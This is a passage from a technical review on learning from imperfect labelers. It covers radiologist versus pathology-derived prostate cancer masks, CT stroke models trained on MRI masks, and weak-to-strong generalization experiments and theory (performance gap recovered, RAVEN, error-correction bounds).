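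The validation set can be small, because the number of images required doesn't depend on the size of the training set. If the network's error never exceeds two pixels, then by Yao and colleagues' formula about 30 images of 256 by 256 pixels are enough to estimate the bias, with 95% confidence, to within one pixel beyond the network's average error. They also report that a single image was enough in practice, but they tested this on the even mix of expansion and shrinkage, which has no overall bias to estimate.

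The basic method also summarizes the bias in one number, which works when the labeler draws every outline too tightly. If the labeler misses a whole lesion and the network learns to do the same, the method has no predicted boundary to move. Correct masks for a few such lesions would reveal the problem, but the network would have to learn what the lesions look like to fix it.

Parikh and colleagues use images that the labeler handled well as their reference. Their method learns separate labeling styles for men and women, then applies the men's style to everyone. With all of the women's masks shrunk, this reduced the gap between men and women from 21.0 to 8.9 points, while two losses designed for random label errors left it at about 21. In a smaller experiment with half of the women's masks shrunk, further training on a few correctly labeled images (200 in one part of the paper, 1,000 in another)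 reduced the gap from 10.7 to 0.5 points. Training only on the men's images reduced it to 1.3 points, so including the women's labels, half of them correct, led to a larger gap than leaving them out. When neither group had cleaner labels, choosing a reference group did not help.

Each of these remedies assumes that someone knows more than the labels contain. This is reasonable in many hospitals, because a specialist can outline 30 scans even if 3,000 would take too long. A less competent labeler can't supply the validation set, because it would contain the same mistakes and the estimated bias would be close to zero.

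If no labeler can see a type of lesion, the labels are the same as they would be if the tissue were healthy. No method that uses only the images and those labels can distinguish the two cases. The trainer needs other evidence, such as findings from pathologists who examine the tissue after surgery.

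## Prostate cancer outlined by radiologists and by pathologists

Prostate cancer is a good source of this kind of evidence because surgeons often treat it by removing the whole gland. Before surgery, a radiologist outlines suspicious areas on an MRI scan. Afterwards, a pathologist can examine the same gland under a microscope. The radiologist is a real labeler who lacks some of the information needed for a correct mask, and the pathologist has it.

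### Why radiologists miss some tumors

A healthy prostate contains many small glands, each a ring of cells around a fluid-filled space. Two of the main MRI measurements, T2 and the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), depend on this fluid. T2 is the time over which the tissue's signal fades, and ADC measures how freely water moves. Most cancers pack the tissue with cells and leave less room for fluid, which lowers both values. A sparse cancer, whose cells are scattered among healthy glands, leaves more of the fluid in place, so it looks more like normal tissue on MRI.

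Chatterjee, Gallan and colleagues (2023), in *Prostate Cancers Invisible on Multiparametric MRI*, compared the scans of 61 patients with their removed prostates. The tissue contained 115 cancers of at least 5 by 5 mm. Radiologists had found 83 from the scans alone, and another 13 became recognizable on the scans once their locations were known from the tissue. The remaining 19, or 17% of all the cancers, could not be seen on the scans even then.

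These 19 tumors were smaller on average, but size alone did not explain why they were invisible. Chatterjee and colleagues compared them with 25 visible tumors of similar size and grade. The invisible tumors contained more fluid-filled space (20% of the tissue versus 13%) and fewer of the cells that line the glands (33% versus 48%). Pathologists rated 8 of the 19 invisible tumors as sparse, compared with 2 of the 25 visible ones. Sparse tumors are common, and *The impact of benign tissue within cancerous regions in the prostate* classifies 37% of 279 lesions as sparse.

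Most invisible tumors are less dangerous. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by Gleason patterns. Pattern 3 is slow-growing (indolent), and patterns 4 and 5 are aggressive. Of the 19 invisible tumors, 11 contained only pattern 3. The other 8 were mainly pattern 3 with some pattern 4, which is enough to count as clinically significant.

Seetharaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of aggressive and indolent prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging*, call the three groups visible, hardly visible and invisible. Invisible tumors show a clear limit of labeler competence, because a radiologist could not outline them from the scan even with unlimited time. Hardly visible tumors are a less clear case. Radiologists might find some of them by looking longer, but the readers in Chatterjee and colleagues' study had the correct answer available when they found theirs.

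A tumor that radiologists miss may still leave a trace in the image. Seetharaman and colleagues trained a model called SPCNet on masks from removed tissue, and it detected up to 18% of the lesions that radiologists had missed. Its overall sensitivity and specificity only approached those of the radiologists, so it must have missed some lesions that they found. Even perfect masks can't teach a student to find a tumor that leaves no trace, only how often healthy-looking tissue turns out to be cancer.

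### Masks from removed tissue

Seetharaman and colleagues made their masks at Stanford in five steps:

1. They printed a 3D mold from the patient's own scan and used it to cut the removed prostate into slices, in the same plane and with the same spacing as the MRI slices.
2. They stained the slices and scanned them under a microscope. Each pixel of these images is 0.0005 mm wide, compared with 0.29 mm in the processed MRI.
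3. A pathologist outlined the cancer on every slice, and an existing model assigned a Gleason pattern to each pixel.
4. Software aligned each tissue image with its MRI slice, first by shifting, rotating and stretching the whole image and then by bending it locally. This step is called registration.
5. They copied the labels across to the MRI.

The masks can include tumors that nobody can see on the scan. Their main weakness is registration error, which is about 2 mm at the edge of the prostate and 3 mm inside it. A 3 mm shift would lower the Dice score of an otherwise perfect outline to 0.73 for a spherical tumor of 2,463 mm³, the average size in the test data described below, and to 0.45 for a small one of 250 mm³.

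### Four sets of labels for the same patients

Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, used this procedure to compare labelers. They trained models on 75 patients who had had their prostates removed and tested them on 40 others. For each patient they had four sets of labels:

- Radiologist labels are the outlines that one of 11 radiologists drew before surgery, as part of routine care.
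- Pathologist labels are outlines that one pathologist drew on the tissue slices.
- Lesion-level model labels come from the Gleason model, with one grade for each whole lesion.
- Pixel-level model labels come from the same Gleason model, with a separate grade for each pixel.

Bhattacharya and colleagues checked the radiologists' outlines against the tissue and kept an outline as cancer only if the Gleason model found cancer in at least 1% of its pixels. This removes most false alarms, which can make up 32% to 50% of radiologists' suspicious findings, according to earlier research. The remaining errors are mostly missed tumors and tumors drawn too small, although the 1% rule can also keep an outline that covers mainly healthy tissue. The experiment therefore tests radiologists with some help from pathology, and unchecked outlines would probably have made worse labels.

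The table compares the two human labelers. The last three rows include only lesions of at least 250 mm³, and the last row is the number of lesions multiplied by their average volume.

| | Radiologists, training | Pathologist, training | Radiologists, test | Pathologist, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with any label | 71 of 75 | 75 of 75 | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Lesions | 76 | 86 | 30 | 44 |
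| Average lesion volume (mm³) | 2,073 | 2,599 | 1,683 | 2,463 |
| Total volume (cm³) | 158 | 224 | 50 | 108 |

Bhattacharya and colleagues report that, in the test group, the average lesion outlined by radiologists had about 68% of the volume of the average lesion outlined by the pathologist. Because this figure compares average sizes, it leaves out the tumors that radiologists missed completely. With those included, the radiologists marked about 47% as much tumor as the pathologist in the test group and 70% in the training group.

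The labels overlapped much less than these differences in volume can explain. The radiologist labels had Dice scores of 0.24 to 0.28 against the three sets of pathology labels. If radiologists had outlined exactly the inner 68% of each tumor, the score would have been 0.81, or 0.63 on average with the nine patients without a radiologist label counted as zero. The rest of the disagreement must come from outlines in different places.

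Registration explains some of this, and skipped slices probably explain more. Doctors rarely need a complete outline, so they often mark a tumor on only a few MRI slices. In one patient, the cancer ran through slices 1 to 4, but the radiologist marked only slices 1 and 2, and the pathologist, for lack of time, marked only 1 and 4. Both labelers could have filled such gaps with more effort, so the low Dice score makes the radiologists look less competent than they are.

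Bhattacharya and colleagues also measured detection using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous region gets a higher score than a randomly chosen cancer-free one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The radiologist labels had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.84 against the pathology labels.

### Whether better labels made better models

Bhattacharya and colleagues trained four architectures on each set of labels, which gave 16 models. Each cell of the table shows AUC and then Dice for detecting any cancer in the 40 surgical patients, scored against the pathologist labels.

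| Training labels | SPCNet | U-Net | Branched U-Net | DeepLabv3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.87 / 0.37 | 0.84 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.34 |
| Pathologist | 0.90 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.38 | 0.82 / 0.29 | 0.86 / 0.32 |
| Gleason model, lesion-level | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.86 / 0.38 | 0.89 / 0.28 | 0.89 / 0.32 |
| Gleason model, pixel-level | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.83 / 0.26 | 0.83 / 0.25 | 0.91 / 0.30 |

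They conclude that models trained on radiologist labels did worse than models trained on pathology labels. The table supports this for detection, where AUC averaged over the four architectures was 0.84 with radiologist labels, 0.86 with pathologist labels and 0.89 with lesion-level labels from the Gleason model. It doesn't support this for outlines, where the average Dice score was about 0.35 with either radiologist or pathologist labels and lower with the Gleason model's labels.

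Even the differences in detection are small for a test on 40 patients. The AUC typically had a standard deviation of about 0.22 between patients, so each average has a standard error of about 0.035. The difference between two models may be less uncertain, since both were tested on the same patients, but a lead of 0.03 is still weak evidence. The U-Net result also changed between versions of the study. In the preprint by Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2021), U-Net scored 0.90 with radiologist labels and 0.85 with pathologist labels. In the published version, it scored 0.84 and 0.87, while the scores of the other three architectures did not change.

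Such different labels led to surprisingly similar Dice scores, possibly because each source has an advantage. Pathologist labels include more of the cancer, but registration puts them slightly out of place. Radiologists draw directly on the MRI, so their outlines line up with the student's input. Also, the most obvious advantage of pathology, that it includes tumors invisible on MRI, may be of little use to a student given only the scan. Better labels should help most with hardly visible tumors, and Chatterjee and colleagues found only 13 of those among 115.

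In the surgical group, the same pathologist and registration software produced both the test labels and one of the training sets. This favors the pathologist-trained models, because a student trained on that set could score higher by learning the pathologist's habits or a consistent registration error. Even so, the pathologist was much better placed than the radiologists to know where the cancer was.

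A second test group of 275 biopsy patients shows the opposite bias. These men had kept their prostates, so the only available masks were radiologists' outlines that a biopsy had confirmed. Against these outlines, the radiologist-trained models had the highest or joint-highest AUC in all four architectures. SPCNet had an AUC of 0.84 when trained on radiologist labels and 0.81 when trained on pathologist labels. The pathologist-trained version marked more regions outside the radiologists' outlines, and its specificity (the share of cancer-free regions left unmarked) was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the radiologist-trained version. Some of these apparent false alarms may be tumors that the radiologists missed. Testing only against radiologists' outlines would make radiologists look like the better labelers.

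The Gleason model is a further complication, because its output determined both which radiologist outlines counted as cancer and the grades of the lesions that the pathologist had outlined. In 69 patients with both a targeted biopsy and a result from this model, the two agreed on 69 of 89 lesions. The model's grade was higher than the biopsy's for 10 lesions and lower for 10. Biopsies can miss the worst part of a tumor, so not all of these disagreements are model errors. Grading errors matter more when the task is to find aggressive cancer than when it is to find any cancer, as in the table.

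The results also come from one hospital and one manufacturer's scanners, and all the surgical patients had cancer. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison on a larger group.

### Whether the students outperformed the radiologists

The important comparison for learning from a less competent labeler is between the radiologists and the students trained on their labels. Bhattacharya and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results allow a rough version on the same 40 patients. The students had Dice scores of 0.31 to 0.37 and AUCs of 0.77 to 0.88, while the radiologist labels had Dice scores of 0.24 to 0.28 and AUCs of 0.75 to 0.84. The radiologists' ranges cover all three pathology references, but the students were scored against the pathologist alone.

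Taken at face value, these numbers show students outperforming their labelers. For SPCNet, the student closes 82% to 87% of the gap in Dice score between the radiologists and the pathologist-trained model, depending on where the radiologists fall in their range. But the whole gap is only 0.11 to 0.15, so this percentage means little. For DeepLabv3+ and the branched U-Net, the percentage exceeds 100% because the radiologist-trained versions had slightly higher Dice scores than the pathologist-trained ones.

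Slices the radiologist skipped could account for much of the lead in Dice. A student that learns what a tumor looks like will tend to mark it on every slice where it appears, including the skipped ones. This improves on the labels, much like filling in the bodies of dogs that pseudo-masks had omitted. But the radiologist could have made the same improvement with more time, so we learn little from it about students of labelers who can't see the tumor.

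The lead in AUC has a different problem. A radiologist's outline only says yes or no, and the AUC of such labels is the average of sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity. A model gives graded probabilities, so ranking doubtful regions correctly also raises its AUC. In the biopsy group, the radiologist-trained SPCNet had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85, which average to about 0.78, but its AUC was 0.84. This suggests that the graded probabilities added about 0.06. Subtracting the same amount from its AUC of 0.87 in the surgical group would give 0.81, which is within the radiologists' range.

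The students may have been trained on better labels than the ones we compare them with. Radiologists marked 70% as much tumor as the pathologist in the training group, but only 47% as much in the test group. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only 40 test patients, but it still makes the radiologists' test labels look worse than the labels the students were trained on.

A better test would look only at tumors that the radiologists missed and count how many the radiologist-trained students found, but the study doesn't report this number. Bhattacharya and colleagues show individual patients in whom the radiologist-trained SPCNet missed a cancer or drew it too small, while the pathology-trained versions did better. Radiologists make the same mistakes, as one would expect if a student learns systematic omissions. The students may have corrected some of the radiologists' errors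 of perception, but the evidence doesn't clearly show it.

Later models have not clearly outperformed radiologists. *Deep Radiomics Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multicenter MRI* (2024) describes a model trained on expert annotations and tested on 200 patients. At the same rate of false alarms, one for every five patients, the model found 73 of 108 significant lesions and radiologists found 91. The model did about as well as radiologists at identifying which patients had significant cancer.

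Training a system on pathology labels doesn't guarantee that it will outperform radiologists either. *Computational Detection of Extraprostatic Extension of Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric MRI* (Moroianu, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) used such labels to build a system that detects cancer spreading outside the prostate. The cancer had spread in 10 of the 49 test patients. The system detected 8 of these cases and radiologists detected 5, but the system also raised false alarms in 28 of the other 39 patients, compared with 9 for the radiologists. It may have detected more cases only because it had a lower cut-off for flagging a patient, not because it was better at reading the scans.

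### Stroke on CT and MRI

Stroke is a similar case with more data. Hospitals usually start with a CT scan because it is fast and widely available, but dead brain tissue is hard to see on CT in the first hours. Diffusion MRI shows it much more clearly because water moves less freely in the damaged cells. The better information comes from a second scan, so nobody has to remove tissue for a pathologist to examine. Only the patients used for training and testing need an MRI, because the trained model works from CT alone.

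Gauriau, Bizzo and colleagues (2023), in *Head CT deep learning model is highly accurate for early infarct estimation*, trained a model on 3,566 patients who had both a CT and an MRI. They outlined the stroke semi-automatically on the MRI, registered the mask to the CT and trained the model to predict it from the CT. They then compared the model with three neuroradiologists, who averaged 25 years' experience, on CT scans from 150 other patients. MRI showed that 90 of these patients had had a stroke.

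| Reader of the CT scan | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Three neuroradiologists | 61–66% | 90–92% |
| Model, counting any predicted stroke | 96% | 72% |
| Model, counting predicted strokes above 1 mL | 82% | 92% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because the specificity is about the same. The model still detected considerably more strokes than the experts, and its advantage was larger in judging stroke size. Of 30 strokes above 50 mL, a threshold that some trials used to select patients for treatment, the model put 29 in the correct size group and the experts put between 7 and 14. The CT scans therefore contained information that experienced readers could not use, and the model learned to use it from MRI masks.

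The 150 patients were a favorable group, because all their strokes were in the territory of one large artery. In a wider group of 364 patients with strokes in different parts of the brain, sensitivity for any stroke was 83% and specificity was 64%. The average Dice score was 0.36 overall and 0.78 for strokes above 50 mL.

Gauriau and colleagues didn't train a second model on outlines that experts had drawn on CT, so their study can't show how much of the advantage came from the MRI masks. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2023) did, in *Non-inferiority of deep learning ischemic stroke segmentation on non-contrast CT within 16-hours*. Three neuroradiologists outlined strokes on the CT scans of 232 patients without seeing any other images. The model learned from the outlines that expert A, the most experienced of the three, drew for 200 of the patients. The table shows Dice scores on the other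 32.

| Compared with | Expert A | Model trained on expert A |
|---|---|---|
| Expert B | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Expert C | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The student, trained on expert A's labels, agreed with the other two experts more than expert A did. We would expect this if training averaged out some of expert A's individual errors, such as uncertain judgments about where a faint edge lies. Ostmeier and colleagues set out only to show that the model agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and it did so on most of their measures.

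But a model can agree with experts and still be inaccurate. All three worked from the same CT scans, and Gauriau and colleagues' experts completely missed between 2 and 7 of the 30 largest strokes when working from CT. Ostmeier and colleagues chose CT outlines partly because few hospitals have many patients with a CT and a diffusion MRI taken close together. They also note that the two scans show different stages of the damage, so a mask from MRI may include tissue that has not yet changed on CT. Training the same model once on each kind of mask for the same patients, and scoring both versions against MRI, would separate the effect of the labels from these other differences.

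## Weak models as labelers for stronger vision models

Studies of human labelers like these radiologists usually have few patients, and researchers cannot adjust how much the labelers know. Burns and colleagues avoid both problems by replacing the person with a weak model, which can label thousands of examples. Researchers can also choose tasks where they already have the correct answers.

### Performance gap recovered

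The method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label a separate set of examples. This model is the weak labeler.
2. Train a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Train the same larger model on correct labels, which gives the full-supervision score.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three models' scores on test examples with correct labels:

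```
PGR = (student − labeler) / (full supervision − labeler)
```

If the labeler scores 60, the student 75 and full supervision 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its labeler, and a negative PGR means it did worse. PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so scores of 88, 89 and 90 also give 0.5.

Most of Burns and colleagues' experiments used language models. On standard text classification tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually around 10%.

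In an appendix, Burns and colleagues repeated the test on photographs from ImageNet. The labeler was AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the students were two DINO networks, which had learned from images without labels. They left the DINO networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images. They tested the classifiers on 10,000 other images. The table shows accuracy in percent.

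| Student | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Same student, correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 42% |

Both students outperformed their labeler. ViT-B/8 gained more points but has the lower PGR because it had more to gain. These models are now old, and the task assigns each photograph a single class, so it involves no outlines. The experiment is still useful because AlexNet's mistakes are failures of recognition, which more time would not fix.

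### Errors that a student can copy

Burns and colleagues describe their labelers' errors as "instance-dependent" and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) question that description in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pointing out that a trained model always gives the same input the same label, so no random process is involved. On this view, all of a weak model's errors are systematic in principle, and what matters in practice is whether the student can learn them.

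Burns and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal features for science questions. They compared three kinds of flawed labels:

- Some labels came from a classifier that used only part of the student's features, so the student could copy it exactly. The student scored little better than the labeler.
- Others were correct labels with random flips, matched to the same accuracy. The student scored far above its labels.
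- In the mixed case, they added random flips to the labels of a classifier that the student could copy. The student returned to roughly that classifier's accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In a more extreme test, they added the weak labeler's answer to the text of every question. This made the answer trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

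Burns and colleagues see two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. The first is that future models may be much better at predicting what a human would say, which would make imitation easier. In their main experiments, however, larger students copied fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller ones did.

The second difference is that their students' pretraining data already contained human-level answers. The weak labels may only have had to bring those answers out, and superhuman answers would not be in the data in the same way. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because DINO learned without labels. But it probably makes the first problem worse, since a linear classifier on fixed features has little freedom to copy AlexNet's mistakes. The second problem would be extreme in an experiment with SAM as the student, because SAM was pretrained on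 correct masks.

### Why PGR does not fit coarse labels

Calculating PGR requires a score for the labeler, but a box has no mask score until some rule turns it into a mask, and the PGR depends heavily on that rule. Suppose an object is an upright ellipse, a student trained on tight boxes reaches an intersection over union of 0.90, and full supervision reaches 0.95.

| Rule for turning the box into a mask | Score of the resulting mask | PGR |
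|---|---|---|
| Fill the whole box | 0.79 | about 0.7 |
| Draw the ellipse that fits inside it | 1.00 | 2 |

The second PGR is absurd because it suggests extraordinary success for a student that did worse than the masks drawn from its labels. Both rows use the same box and the same student. With real photographs, a developer could also give the box to SAM and get a third score.

Scribbles and partial outlines have the same problem. For example, the coarse Cityscapes polygons are nearly all correct but score below 50% mIoU as complete masks. A student could close much of the gap to full supervision by filling in unlabeled pixels, without correcting any mistakes.

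PGR should measure how far a student gets beyond what its labeler knows. The deeper problem with using the filled box as the labeler's score is that it counts detail the labeler left out as detail they couldn't have provided. Someone who draws a box around a dog could also have outlined the dog, so their own mask score would be close to full supervision and there would be almost no gap to recover.

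### Labelers working on unfamiliar images

In Burns and colleagues' ImageNet test, AlexNet labeled the same kind of photographs it had trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied what happens when the images are unfamiliar to the labeler. They used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 19 types of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog. AlexNet trained on undamaged photographs and then labeled damaged ones. The researchers trained a DINO student on these labels and tested it on other images with the same type of damage.

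Without damage, the PGR was 74%. Jeon and colleagues report that the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of the 19 types of damage, a count that comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. The student did worse on 6 types with the standard AlexNet and on 14 with AlexNets whose last layer they had retrained from different random starting points. The result for fog in the second version is inconsistent, with a negative PGR but a slight gain in accuracy. If the accuracy is right, the overall count falls from 11 to 10.

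The table gives accuracy in percent for five types of damage in the second version. RAVEN is Jeon and colleagues' remedy.

| Damage | AlexNet | Student | Student with RAVEN | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered color saturation | 44.3 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| JPEG compression | 35.7 | 35.0 | 36.3 | 53.2 |
| Altered contrast | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 52.4 |
| Impulse noise | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 38.3 |
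| Glass blur | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 31.8 |

The student's losses were small, less than two points even for glass blur, but its failure to improve is more striking. On images with altered contrast, it got only 8.5% with AlexNet's labels, compared with the 52.4% it could reach with correct ones. This still counts as a success because the PGR is slightly above zero.

These results also suggest that AlexNet's errors were systematic. On images with impulse noise, only 4% of its labels were correct. If the rest had been spread evenly over the other 999 classes, the correct class would still have been about 40 times as common as any wrong one, and a student trained on enough images could have learned it. AlexNet must have given many of the damaged images the same few wrong classes, or repeatedly confused the same classes with each other.

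RAVEN uses several weak labelers and learns how much to rely on each:

1. Train several weak models, in most experiments identical except for their random starting points.
2. Start training the student only on images where all the weak models agree, and give each model equal weight.
3. Move on to all the images. The training label is now a weighted average of the weak models' predictions.
4. Alternate between adjusting the student to fit the labels and adjusting the weights to favor the weak models that agree with the student.

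Without the warm-up on easy images, an untrained student would give the most weight to whichever labeler happened to match its initial predictions. By the end of training, RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate labeler, even though it had no correct labels.

Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN on three natural changes in the data, using DINO ViT-B/8 as the student. The last row shows ImageNet without any change.

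| Images | AlexNet | Student, one labeler | RAVEN, three labelers | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals, new camera locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet, no change | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

Over the three changed datasets, the average PGR was 1.8% with one labeler, 10.4% with a plain average of three labelers and 16.1% with RAVEN. The 55% improvement that Jeon and colleagues report for RAVEN over plain averaging is relative, and the absolute difference is 5.7 percentage points. More than half of the total gain came from plain averaging, which removes errors that differ between labelers.

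RAVEN has more trouble removing errors that the labelers share. To explain why it finds the best labeler, Jeon and colleagues assume that the group's combined prediction usually matches that labeler's. If most of the labelers make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong label, so some of the "easy" images will be mislabeled from the start. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that using different random starting points may not capture the diversity of human annotators, but RAVEN also did best when the labelers had different architectures or training data, with average PGRs of about 10%.

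### SAM as a labeler for cell nuclei

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training...*, a December 2025 preprint by Bai and colleagues, applies the idea to segmenting cell nuclei in images of rat brain tissue, where nuclei often overlap. The labeler is SAM, which tends to outline only the visible part of a nucleus that lies partly behind another. Bai and colleagues prompted SAM with a dense grid of points, then used simple rules to remove duplicate masks and masks that merged several nuclei. They also pasted nuclei on top of one another to create training examples of overlap.

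Their student is an extended version of Mask R-CNN, a standard network for instance segmentation. They trained it on 2,494 image tiles from the left half of a brain slice and tested it on 100 hand-checked tiles from the right half. AJI+ measures overlap across all nuclei and penalizes missed ones. Panoptic quality measures how well the model both finds and outlines nuclei.

| Model | Image channels | AJI+ | Panoptic quality |
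|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, after cleaning (the labeler) | 2 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| Ordinary Mask R-CNN | 2 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Same, with pasted overlaps | 2 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Full student, with pasted overlaps | 8 | 77.3 | 76.7 |

The full student outperformed its labels by 1.3 points on AJI+ and 2.0 on panoptic quality, but it had six image channels that SAM did not receive, including markers that help tell neighboring cells apart. The ordinary Mask R-CNN is the fairer comparison because it used the same two channels as SAM. It outperformed the labels by 0.3 points on AJI+ and 1.3 on panoptic quality. With one score per model and 100 tiles from a single slice, an AJI+ difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance.

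SAM is also an unusual weak labeler, since its pretraining was far larger than the student's. It is weak only at this task, where it has trouble with overlapping nuclei and cannot use the extra channels. The student learned both from SAM's masks and from the developers' knowledge of what correct masks look like and where SAM fails. The developers knew that nuclei are rarely concave, so they left concave masks out of the outline training, and they built the artificial overlaps to teach the student something SAM had missed.

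Bai and colleagues did not train the student on correct masks, so its PGR is unknown. A gain of two points could therefore be most of the available improvement or a small part of it.

### When students correct their labelers

Lang and colleagues distinguish two ways a student model can improve on flawed labels. In pseudo-label correction, the student correctly labels examples the labeler got wrong, and in coverage expansion, it does well on examples the labeler left unlabeled.

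The distinction applies well to segmentation. A model trained on correct scribbles needs coverage expansion to label the unmarked pixels, whereas one trained on a misplaced tumor outline needs pseudo-label correction. Models trained on scribbles or boxes can therefore do very well without correcting a labeler's mistakes.

Lang and colleagues explain correction through neighbors, which are examples that a good student should treat alike, such as two paraphrases of a sentence. Suppose most wrongly labeled examples have correctly labeled neighbors. A student that gives neighbors the same answer can't copy the wrong labels without also getting many correct ones wrong, so the labels are easier to fit if it ignores the errors. Their bound, for examples of a single true class, is

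```
student's error ≤ d + e · (1 − 1.5c) + r · 2e / (1 − 2e)
```

The symbols mean:

- e is the labeler's error rate on this class, which must be below one half.
- d is how often the student disagrees with the labeler.
- r is the share of examples where the student treats some neighbors differently.
- c measures how well correct and wrong labels are mixed. Any large enough group containing a share s of the correctly labeled examples must have neighbors among at least c · s of the wrongly labeled ones.

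Suppose the labeler is wrong 20% of the time, and the student disagrees with it 15% of the time and always treats neighbors alike. If c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.15 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.2) = 0.11, so it must have corrected some of the labeler's mistakes. If c is 0.2, the bound is 0.29, so the student could be worse than the labeler.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with a labeler that called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", called it negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on pretrained sentence features. The table shows error rates, using the student's worst result from five runs.

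| Reviews | c | Labeler's error | Student's error, labeled reviews | Student's error, unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The student corrected most of the labeler's mistakes on negative reviews. It corrected none overall on positive reviews, but it still did much better than guessing on the positive reviews that had no label. So coverage expansion can work when pseudo-label correction fails, even with the same student and labeler.

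The theory also fits the photographs where pseudo-masks omitted dogs' bodies, since similar bodies were labeled correctly elsewhere. If rails are labeled "train" in every image, the wrongly labeled pixels have no correctly labeled neighbors. The theorem doesn't apply to that case anyway, because it requires the labeler to be right more than half of the time. AlexNet's accuracy was below 50% on all 19 kinds of damaged images, so it fails this requirement for at least some classes on each kind.

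Bai and colleagues used the theorem to explain their nuclei results. On 100 training tiles, SAM had an error rate of 0.19 and the student 0.16. The bound on the student's error was 0.32, which is consistent with the improvement but doesn't predict it, since a student much worse than SAM would also satisfy it. Because the theorem covers only classification, they had to treat each nucleus as either right or wrong.

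### Gain and disagreement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a simpler condition for tasks where the answer is a number. They measure both error and disagreement as average squared differences and prove that

```
student's error ≤ labeler's error − disagreement between student and labeler
```

For example, suppose two scans each show a 10 ml tumor, and the labeler estimates 6 ml for one and 12 ml for the other. The student cannot tell the scans apart, so it must give both the same estimate, and 9 ml fits the labels best. The labeler's average squared error is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, the average squared disagreement between student and labeler is (9 + 9)/2 = 9, and the student's squared error is 10 − 9 = 1.

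The student improves on the labeler only because it can represent the truth but not the labeler's errors. If it could tell the scans apart, it would learn the labeler's values of 6 ml and 12 ml, so it would agree with the labeler exactly and be no more accurate.

The proof is geometric. Each possible set of answers is a point, and the distance between two points measures how much the sets differ. Training finds the point closest to the labeler's that the student can reach. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can also reach the truth, and that it can reach any blend of two reachable points, as a linear classifier on fixed features can. Every point on the line between the student's point and the truth is then reachable, so none of them is closer to the labeler's point than the student's is. The angle at the student's point is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows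 from the Pythagorean theorem.

A large disagreement is a good sign only under these assumptions. A student that cannot represent the correct labeling may disagree with its labeler because the student is wrong. This could have happened in Jeon and colleagues' experiments, where students were also linear classifiers on fixed features but often did worse than AlexNet. On images with impulse noise, the student reached only 38.3% accuracy even with correct labels, so it was far from able to represent the correct labeling. Those experiments also measured classification accuracy, which the theorem doesn't cover.

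Charikar and colleagues suggest using the inequality to choose the labeler with the smallest difference between its error and its disagreement with the student. Disagreement is easy to measure, but measuring the labeler's error requires correct answers.

Training the student to match the labeler also limits the gain. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proves that, in classification, the student's improvement can't exceed a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the labeler. Ordinary training minimizes this disagreement, which lowers the limit.

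Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in their language experiments. When the student was much more capable than the labeler, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the labeler's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the final PGR on text tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak required correct labels.

They also tried a loss that encourages the student to keep its own confident answers when these conflict with the labels. This is useful only if those answers tend to be right where the labeler is wrong. With the weakest labeler and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped much less on Jeon and colleagues' three changed image datasets, where average accuracy rose from 46.8% to 47.2%.

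### Better than the labeler but still wrong

A student can also outperform its labeler without learning the truth. In the tumor example, the student's answer of 9 ml is better than the labels on average, but more scans with the same labeling pattern would never move it to the true volume of 10 ml.

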